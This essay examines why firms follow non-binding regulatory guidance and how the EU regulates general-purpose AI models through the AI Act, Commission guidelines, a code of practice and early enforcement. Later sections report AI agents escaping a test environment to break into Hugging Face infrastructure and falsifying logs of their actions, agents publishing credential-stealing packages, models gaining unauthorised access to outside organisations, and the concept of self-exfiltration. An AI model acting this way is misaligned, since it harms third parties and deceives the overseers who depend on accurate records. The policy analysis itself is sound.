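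## Why some guidance was followed and some was ignored

Device makers almost always sent the FDA the security documents its reviewers asked for, years before Congress required them. Most developers of automated cars never published the safety assessment that NHTSA asked for. Neither request was binding. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, tried to explain such differences by talking to people who write guidance or have to decide whether to follow it.

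Parrillo held his 135 interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter of the interviewees worked for federal agencies, almost half for industry, and most of the rest for advocacy groups and unions. Their experience covered environmental protection, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health care and banking. He started with people he knew through the Administrative Conference of the United States and asked them who else to interview.

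### Four pressures to follow guidance

A company that needs an agency's approval has the most obvious reason to follow its guidance. A drug maker may spend $100 million on a trial before it learns whether the FDA will accept the results, so it designs the trial the way the FDA recommends. A former senior FDA official advised applicants to find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue".

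Whether a company follows guidance depends largely on whether delay hurts it. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and every further question from officials sets it back against competitors. A paper mill can keep running under its old emissions permit while the EPA considers a new one, so it has more freedom to argue. Pesticide makers follow EPA guidance closely until the agency registers their product. After that, the EPA can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding, so the makers can refuse its requests.

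Companies that deal with the same regulator for years have a different reason to comply. Examiners from one agency or another visit a typical bank about once a year, and work at the largest banks all year round. No bank can obey every rule all the time, so banks want examiners to treat their mistakes as honest ones. A former Federal Reserve official told Parrillo that a bank should never answer an examiner by saying "it was only guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticised a bank by citing his own article in a Federal Reserve magazine, and the bank did not object. But a researcher who had worked in consumer finance thought a bank might antagonise its regulator over a business worth $100 million, though not over one worth $10 million or $20 million.

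A third pressure to follow guidance comes from inside the firm. Drug and device companies have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mostly by scientists and engineers, whose main asset is their relationship with the FDA. Many other large firms have hired compliance officers, sometimes by the hundred, since federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes in 1991. Many of these employees are not lawyers and care little whether a request comes from a regulation or a bulletin. The chief regulatory officer of one device maker said that bringing a lawyer to a meeting with FDA reviewers was "the last thing you want to do". The agency may therefore never hear a good objection to a guidance document, even when the company's lawyers have one.

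Finally, a firm may fear a single enforcement case, even if it needs no approval and expects never to meet the regulator again.

### The arithmetic of a single case

Parrillo lists what a firm weighs when it considers the risk of enforcement. Put together, his factors make an inequality. The firm complies if

C < p × (K + q × S)

Here C is the yearly cost of complying, and p is the chance that the agency detects the departure and brings a case that year. K is what the case costs the firm whatever the result, including lawyers, managers' time and bad publicity. q is the chance that the agency proves a violation, and S is the cost of the sanction. The figures below are invented.

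| | Small factory, guidance | Small factory, binding rule | Hospital, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a case in a year (p) | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of the case itself (K) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $1m |
| Chance of a finding (q) | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Sanction (S) | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50m |
| Firm complies if the yearly cost is below | $225 | $245 | $5.2m |

If officials recommend machine guards that cost $10,000 a year, the factory will not buy them. Making the recommendation a binding rule raises the chance of a finding, but it adds only $20 to what the factory would be willing to spend, because inspectors hardly ever come. The hospital, by contrast, would pay up to $200,000 a year to avoid the case even if its lawyers were certain of winning (q = 0), so a firm can follow guidance that it believes is legally wrong.

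Real sanctions vary just as widely. Federal health officials bar roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year from programmes such as Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, and several hospitals have closed soon after such a ban. But fines on large companies are often a manageable share of revenue. The damage from bad publicity depends on who was harmed. According to the research Parrillo reviews, a company accused of accounting fraud loses about seven times as much in share value as it later pays in penalties and settlements. For pollution, the loss is about equal to the payments, probably because the victims are not the company's customers or investors.

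The inequality assumes that a firm cares only about average cost, but a firm facing closure may refuse to take the risk. It also leaves out the possibility that the guidance is good advice, which a firm would follow for its own reasons.

### Fields where the pressure was weak

Parrillo found four areas in which firms were less likely to follow guidance. One was workplace safety outside large companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has so few inspectors that it could visit each employer about once a century. A 29-year OSHA veteran said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed the agency's guidance "not at all". A separate safety agency inspects each mine four times a year, and a former employee of both agencies said that mine operators received guidance all the time as a normal part of business.

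Another was consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no power of approval in this field and does not carry out regular inspections. Before it had a binding rule on companies that cheated people in debt, it sued about 25 of them and had to prove each violation from scratch. Its former head of consumer protection said the rule then let the agency bring cases quickly and drove the companies to abandon their schemes. A binding rule achieved almost nothing in the factory example, but here it made cases so much easier that the FTC could bring many of them, which raised p as well as q.

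The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had more influence over the roughly 150 large banks it supervised than over the more than 15,000 other firms under its authority, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. Many of those firms hoped to avoid the bureau's attention.

The last area was construction on land that might count as protected water. An owner who asks the Army Corps of Engineers whether he needs a permit gets an answer based on guidance and has little choice but to accept it. If he builds without asking, the EPA has to find him and prove its case.

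### The account applied to seven regimes

| Regime | Source of pressure | Speed of change | Who took part | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged loans | The same examiners, year after year | Answers after 19 months; two of three agencies withdrew everything after almost 13 years | 16 letters on the draft; no comment period for the answers or the withdrawal | Lending fell only after the 2014 answers |
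| Bank models | The same examiners, year after year | New text after 15 years | No comment period in 2011 or 2026 | Unknown, because findings are confidential |
| British insurance sales | Penalties, and free complaints by customers | Principles unchanged; new guidance after five years | Two rounds of consultation | Banks sued, lost and paid billions |
| Health software | Need for FDA permission, if the product is a device | Almost six years to a first final text; under six months to reverse on blood pressure | Comments on two drafts; none sought in 2026 | WHOOP kept its feature and the FDA changed its guidance |
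| Device cybersecurity | Need for FDA permission | Nine years to a new final text, then two more versions in under two and a half years | More than 1,800 comments on the 2022 draft | Makers sent what reviewers asked for; Congress made part of it law |
| American automated cars | Almost none before a crash or defect | Three versions in about two years | Developers wrote their own assessments | 23 of 66 companies with California permits had published one by 2020 |
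| British and UN automated cars | Approval before sale | Full British system due in 2027; the first UN rule took two years to raise its speed limit | Public consultations in Britain; industry sat in the UN drafting groups | Too early to know |

Device cybersecurity and American automated cars fit Parrillo's account best. The FDA could refuse a device application, while NHTSA could do nothing to a company that ignored its request. NHTSA revised its guidance often, but that did not make up for the lack of consequences.

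The need for approval gives an agency leverage over companies that accept that they need it. WHOOP denied that its blood-pressure feature was a device at all, so it is not a true exception, even though it publicly defied an agency that could go to court to seize its product.

The record on leveraged loans is harder to reconcile with the account. Banks had the same examiners in 2013 as in 2015, yet they cut their lending only after the agencies said which loans would bring criticism. A long relationship apparently makes a bank attentive to what its examiners want, but the bank still has to know what that is. In terms of the inequality, the change could be a rise in the banks' estimate of p, but nobody outside the banks knows what they estimated, so this explanation would fit almost any outcome.

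Unlike the cautious American banks in Parrillo's interviews, British banks took their regulator to court. This may be because the dispute involved billions of pounds, far more than the amount at which Parrillo's interviewee thought a bank might resist. They also sued through their trade association. The device executive who kept lawyers out of meetings said that he sometimes sought changes to guidance anonymously through such a body, to avoid annoying the FDA. British banks also faced an unusual kind of pressure, because customers could bring complaints themselves and the chance of a case did not depend on the regulator's staff. The nearest equivalent in Parrillo's study is Medicare, where private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf.

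Carmakers' promise to fit automatic braking is the clearest case that the four pressures do not explain. The companies largely kept it, although they needed no approval and faced no penalty. Fear of a future rule may have helped. Similarly, an official at an advocacy group told Parrillo that makers of antibiotics stopped promoting them to speed the growth of farm animals because they expected a binding rule otherwise. But the carmakers' promise was also easy to keep, and the available evidence is not enough to separate the two causes.

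The table is a weak test of the account for other reasons too. The seven regimes are not a random sample, and their outcomes were known before the comparison. Only the research on leveraged loans measured behaviour before and after the guidance and compared banks with other lenders. None of the seven cases includes evidence about compliance staff, who may matter a great deal.

Parrillo's interviews show how guidance influences people but not how often it does. In a 2022 review on the legal site Jotwell, Edward Rubin made this point but argued that agreement among several people with decades of experience is still convincing evidence. The interviewees did not always agree. Some lawyers told Parrillo that companies were wrong to fear that the FDA would punish them for arguing with it by delaying their next product, though even a mistaken fear can make a company comply.

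### Who influences guidance

Companies can try to change guidance before an agency publishes it or ask for an exception afterwards. Exceptions are harder to get than the word "guidance" suggests, partly because of other companies. If the EPA excuses one refinery from a recommendation, its competitors will complain or demand the same treatment. Parrillo suggests that agencies practice "principled flexibility", which means publishing the reasons for each exception and then granting it to everyone in the same position. Many agencies don't have the staff time for this, and officials often find it easier to refuse everyone.

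Loud opposition to guidance does not prove that companies feel bound by it. Lawyers and former officials told Parrillo that trade associations and law firms led the fights against OSHA guidance, which most employers ignored. One lawyer said that getting member companies to support a challenge was often "like pulling teeth". The banking lobby's complaints about model risk guidance are similarly poor evidence of how much it constrained an ordinary bank.

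Few studies examine who comments on draft guidance, partly because records are sparse. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* found that American agencies had no uniform process for issuing guidance, no common approach to consulting the public and no archive of old documents. Medicines are an exception. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the comments on each draft guideline with its replies, and the FDA keeps a public file of the comments it receives. Boesen and colleagues (2021), in *EMA and FDA psychiatric drug trial guidelines*, used these records to count the comments on guidelines for testing psychiatric drugs and sort the commenters by conflict of interest. They also requested the EMA's own declarations of interests, and were still reporting on that request three years later in *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from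 the European Medicines Agency*. None of the earlier studies discussed in that paper had focused on corporate influence over the writing of such guidelines.

There is better evidence that consultation can change a text. Campbell, Tabiri‐Essuman and colleagues (2016), in *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions*, looked at 183 drafts on medical procedures from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service. Members of the public, professionals or companies responded to 159 of them, and the institute changed guidance as a result. Because the institute was advising doctors and hospitals, its experience may not carry over to an agency that regulates companies.

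Patients can also propose guidance. *How a patient advocacy group developed the first proposed draft guidance document* (Furlong, Bridges and colleagues, 2015) describes how Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, an American charity, wrote a proposed FDA guidance document on drugs for Duchenne, a fatal muscle disease, and submitted it to the agency. One of the paper's eleven authors worked for Shire, a drug company. Patients and manufacturers may both want faster approval, so a patient group's involvement does not guarantee an independent check on industry.

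### Whether agencies use guidance to avoid scrutiny

According to a Jotwell review, the law professor Todd Rakoff noticed in 2000 that agencies seemed to be issuing more guidance, and others suspected they were doing so to avoid the burden of making regulations. *Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso 2010) tested that suspicion by comparing the numbers of guidance documents and regulations that five agencies, including the EPA and the FDA, issued from 1996 to 2006.

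Agencies issued 11.4 guidance documents per regulation in a president's third year and only 2.3 in the eighth, though the eighth-year figure comes from the Clinton administration alone. If officials used guidance to avoid scrutiny, they should have relied on it more at the end of a president's time in office, when they had no time left to finish a regulation. They should also have preferred it when Congress was hostile, but agencies that faced more congressional hearings issued slightly less guidance per regulation, and so did agencies that faced more court cases. Agencies issued more guidance when different parties held Congress and the White House, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

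Raso also found that fifteen departments and agencies had 723 "significant" guidance documents in force in August 2008, and had issued 9,338 significant regulations since 1993. A document could count as significant if, for example, it affected the economy by $100 million a year. President George W. Bush's appointees had revised only about an eighth of the guidance, and two-thirds of the revisions were at the Transportation Department, where most documents dealt with technical safety standards. Raso reasoned that a new administration would have rewritten more of the guidance if its predecessors had used it for contentious policy.

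This is useful evidence against the idea that agencies routinely use guidance to avoid scrutiny, but it has gaps. The counts of significant documents leave out the FDA, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which wrote much of the guidance in the cases above. Raso could list only documents still in force, so any that Bush's appointees had withdrawn outright would be missing. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the leveraged-loan guidance in this way in 2025.

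Later evidence is inconclusive. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* counted more than 73,000 federal guidance items in autumn 2020 and almost 110,000 in summer 2022, after President Biden lifted restrictions on guidance. The foundation campaigns against what it sees as regulatory overreach, and the count does not show why officials issued the documents. Parrillo, like Raso, doubts that bad faith is common, though he heard of possible examples. After the White House approved a regulation on drug labels in 2006, the FDA quickly issued about twenty guidance documents, which a former FDA lawyer said many people saw as an "end run" by career staff around the approved text.

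### Guidance that loosens a rule

Most complaints about guidance come from companies that find it too strict. As Parrillo recounts, the law professor Nina Mendelson argued in 2007 that the people a law protects have a harder time challenging guidance that is too lenient. A company can refuse to comply, wait for the agency to bring a case and argue in court that the agency has misread the law. If the agency instead announces that it will leave a product alone, there is no case. For example, if the FDA chooses not to act against a heart-risk score, a patient who distrusts the score has no enforcement action to appeal.

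In 1987 a US federal appeals court struck down FDA guidance that set contamination levels below which the agency would not act against food producers. The court held that the FDA had bound itself without giving the people who might eat the food a chance to comment. Agencies often responded by adding disclaimers instead of taking comments. Mendelson's *Guidance Documents and Regulatory Beneficiaries* noted that guidance documents now typically deny any binding effect on companies or the agency, but often still change what companies do.

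A disclaimer leaves the agency free to be stricter in a particular case, but somebody has to ask for that. Companies ask for exceptions because they are present when officials decide, while advocacy groups are usually absent and may never learn of the decision. A former senior lawyer at the Transportation Department told Parrillo that he had never heard of such a group joining an individual enforcement case. Companies can also often rely on lenient guidance despite the disclaimer. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff issue "no-action letters" promising not to recommend enforcement against a particular transaction. The letters give little legal protection, but the commission appears never to have acted against a company that followed one in good faith.

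Mendelson proposed a right to petition agencies to revise or repeal guidance. Ronald Levin, another law professor, thinks the public already has one. But a petition may come too late to prevent harm, because lenient guidance stays in effect while the agency considers the petition. Parrillo would have agencies invite comments before they publish guidance. He accepts that this costs money and delays advice that companies need, but he considers a large deregulatory effect one of the strongest reasons to do it.

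American agencies loosened their policies on leveraged loans, bank models and health software in 2025 and 2026 without first publishing proposals for comment. All of these changes came under one administration, so they may not reflect a lasting practice. By contrast, the foot-brake requirement for cars is in a binding regulation, so NHTSA had to publish its proposal to relax it, and road-safety groups could object before the change took effect.

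## The European Union's guidelines and code for general-purpose AI models

The EU regulates the most capable AI models through broad duties in the AI Act, guidelines from the European Commission and a code of practice, a mix that includes nearly all the instruments in the earlier cases. A model developer needs no approval before it sells a model, unlike a company that wants to put a self-driving car on British roads. However, it must notify the Commission of its most capable models, and the Commission can investigate it at any time.

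### Which text answers which question

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Under the Act, a company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name is its "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to free and open-source models.

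Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it is open-source. All these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Commission can change that threshold by delegated act, and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. The Act gives no number for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission supplied one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its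 training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

| Question | Where the answer is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| What must a provider do? | The Act | Parliament and Council |
| When does the law presume systemic risk? | The Act: above 10^25 operations | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Which models are general-purpose? | The Act, in words; the guidelines, with the 10^23 test | The Commission alone, for the test |
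| When does modifying a model make a company its provider? | The guidelines: more than a third of the original training compute | The Commission alone |
| Which safety measures are enough? | The code of practice, for companies that sign it | Outside experts and companies, working with the Commission's AI Office |
| How may the Commission inspect a model? | The Act and a binding regulation of July 2026 | The Commission, with a committee of member states |

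The threshold of 10^23 training operations is only a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds it, but the Commission would not call that model general-purpose because it does only one task. A model below the threshold could count if its abilities were unusually broad.

### One modified model

Suppose a Spanish software company takes an open language model and trains it further on legal documents. The model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read. For large models of the standard design, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

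compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter needs per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. The original training therefore took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The model is general-purpose, with 63 times the compute in the Commission's test, but it is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

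The Act recognizes that modifying a model can create a new one, but does not specify when. According to the Commission, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute, here 2.1 × 10^24 operations, as an indication of such a change.

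| | Light tuning | Heavy retraining | Very heavy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional tokens | 0.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Compute used by the Spanish company | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Share of the original compute | 1.3% | 40% | 67% |
| Does the company become a provider? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total compute behind the model | 6.4 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
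| Presumed systemic risk? | No | No | Yes |

After heavy retraining, the company has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Very heavy retraining brings more duties, because the Commission expects a provider that starts from existing weights (a model's trained parameters) to count the compute used to train them. The total then passes 10^25 floating-point operations, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. The company may use benchmark results to argue that its model for lawyers is far less advanced than the world's best models, but it may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, since the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. Until the Commission accepts the argument about the model's capabilities, the company has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

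The outcome also depends on what the original developer discloses. If the Spanish company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22. The light tuning exceeds that figure, so the company could become the model's provider after changing it by about 1 percent.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much some changes affect risk. Developers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of extra training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Such a change could greatly increase systemic risk while using far below the threshold of one third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the person who made the change as the provider, because the test is only indicative, but it could not use the threshold to support its case. It has acknowledged that few modifications currently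 meet the test and that it may change its approach.

### What the guidelines and the code can do in law

The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. A company that disagrees with them can challenge a decision against it in court. Until then, it faces only the Commission's interpretation, because the Commission alone enforces the duties on model providers.

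The guidelines may also restrain the Commission. In competition cases such as *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court has held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines on fines without good reasons. A developer fined over a model trained with just under 10^23 operations could make the same argument, but it would be weaker because the Commission reserved the right to assess each case on its facts, and because these guidelines interpret the law rather than set a policy on penalties.

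A provider can use the code of practice to show that it complies with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that follows this chapter writes a framework for managing those risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model.

Signing the code is optional, but the Commission has made it easier to sign than not to. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own measures, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

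Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission did not identify a legal basis for requiring these reports from non-signatories, except when it formally requests information. This gap may matter little, because the Commission can make that request, and a company that insists on waiting for it may make the regulator suspicious.

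The code is also meant to be temporary. European standards bodies are expected to produce harmonised standards, and companies that follow them will get a legal presumption of compliance, which the code does not provide.

### When is an AI incident serious?

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Parliament and Council defined the term only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and added the chapter on models late in the negotiations without adapting the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

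- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved (copies of the models working on their own) joined the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done. The incident does not clearly match anything on the list. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and that "property" in this definition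 seems to mean physical things.

The Commission had filled the gap a year earlier. Its guidelines define serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a copy of the model leaves the developer's control, possibly by the model's own action. Measure 9.3 of the code uses similar wording and gives signatories five days to send a first report on such a breach.

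There is a good argument for the wider reading. Parliament and the Council required incident reports so that the regulator would learn about systemic risks, and a hacking model is a better example of such a risk than most of what the definition lists. EU courts consider a provision's purpose as well as its words. The institute finds the Commission's reading compelling for these reasons. But a court might well hesitate to fine a company for not reporting something that the Act's definition leaves out, since changing the definition would take an amendment.

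Companies' behaviour so far is mixed. OpenAI, which has signed the code, reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The two non-binding texts may have prompted that report, although OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly and had little to gain by not telling the regulator. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this.

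The scope of the Act raises a second difficulty. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released it on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the break-in at Hugging Face. The institute thinks that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If an attack involved only a company's internal models, the reporting duty might not apply.

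The guidelines leave largely open how providers' duties apply while a model is being developed. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, long before release, and expects providers to manage systemic risk from then on. It also regards a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. Orrick noted in 2025 that officials had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contained no significant explanation. A year later, this was the main legal question in the Commission's first investigation.

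### Guidance on the code

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on October 28, 2026, is a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, risk owners manage the risks day to day, while others responsible for assurance check independently that the arrangements work. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 concern resources and a healthy "risk culture".

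The report interprets the measures as lawyers interpret statutes, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, and by taking account of general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the measures with good practice in other dangerous industries and ends with implementation priorities and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist.

A company that wants to know who should be in charge of risk can therefore start from the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, then read the code's commitment, the measure under it, the report and finally the checklist. Only the Act's duty is law. The detail is useful because a phrase like "risk assurance" means little to an engineer, and the Commission could publish the checklist without asking Parliament. But each document depends on the one above it, and a company that follows the checklist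 exactly has no guarantee that a court would accept the result. Officials might also start to treat the checklist as a minimum. According to members of Congress, American bank examiners did something similar with a footnote in the 2011 model risk guidance.

### How companies shaped the texts

The Commission published a working paper for the guidelines and took comments from April 22 to May 22, 2025. It also consulted member states and a pool of technical experts. Several changes between the working paper and the final text eased the burden on developers. Orrick's comparison lists most of them.

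| | Working paper, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test for a general-purpose model | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Effect of meeting the test | A presumption that the company must rebut | An "indicative criterion" |
| A developer that retrains its own model | Could create a new model with its own duties | Always the same model |
| Modifying someone else's model | More than a third of the compute makes the company a provider | The same figure, but only as an indication |
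| Non-signatories of the code | Must show compliance by other means | The same, plus reports to the AI Office and probably more requests |

The first change, from 10^22 to 10^23 operations, is the easiest to assess. By the Commission's formula, a model with one billion parameters would reach the old figure after training on 1.7 trillion tokens and the new one after 17 trillion. The Commission explained in a footnote that its earlier examples had included models trained by universities and non-profit groups purely for research, and that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover. It then listed eight widely used models as evidence for the new figure.

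The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence fits it a little awkwardly. A recital of the Act (introductory text explaining the law's aims) states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, yet the Commission estimates its compute at 7.5 × 10^22, below the new threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters is above it. The Commission did not identify who had asked for the higher figure, so the footnote is the best evidence of why the Commission raised the threshold.

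The last row shows that the consultation also made the text stricter in one respect, even though other changes weakened it. Companies that had not signed the code now faced a reporting expectation that was not in the working paper.

Companies had more influence over the code. The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write it, and invited nearly a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society to comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers also met them in separate workshops, and campaign groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected.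 The change suited companies, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic risks, so it isn't clear whose argument persuaded the drafters.

The experts submitted the final code on July 10, 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The code was more than two months late, and the duties it explained took effect about three weeks later.

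More than twenty companies had signed the code by early August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer was on the first list. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

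He had a point about at least one measure, since the code's reporting duty covers cyberattacks that the Act's definition arguably omits. But the Commission takes the same view of cyberattacks in its guidelines, which apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, and refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the Act's duties. Meta did keep the freedom to design its own measures and, if necessary, to defend them before a court that has never approved the code.

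### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. It promised to assume good faith and help signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises them as powers to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

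*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a binding procedure under which the European Commission can demand access to the weights and source code of a model and the computers that run it, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests officials ran. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous twelve months.

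The Commission can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company thus has binding rights in an investigation, but the safety measures it will be judged on are mostly in texts that bind neither it nor the Commission.

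Published figures for the Commission's AI staff cover different groups. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that called the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

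The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The document was called a "Simple request for information", which he thought was an understatement. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

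Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the Commission's questions, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that does not answer a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

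The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents, which included the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control.

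Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these cases. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could not act on a model until its release, even when the testing itself had caused harm. The opposing argument is that providers must manage a model's risks throughout its life, and that both companies had models on the EU market. The Act also requires providers to carry out adversarial testing, so it would be strange if it did not apply when that testing went wrong.

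By late November the Commission had sent the two companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Sixteen weeks after its powers began, the Commission was still gathering information, and there was no public report of a fine, a recall or a restriction on any model.

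### Declarations and cooperation

In November three policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these, particularly those about compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where justified, fines or removal from the market.

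The compute estimate illustrates their concern. A provider may calculate the figure by any method, and the Commission asks that it be accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold, and still be within the margin. A company also need not count the compute behind a large "parent" model when it trains a smaller one to imitate it, although the smaller model may inherit many of the parent's abilities. Nor need it count research that led to better training methods. There are practical reasons for these exclusions, but an outsider who knew only the size of a company's data centre could not work out whether a model was above the threshold.

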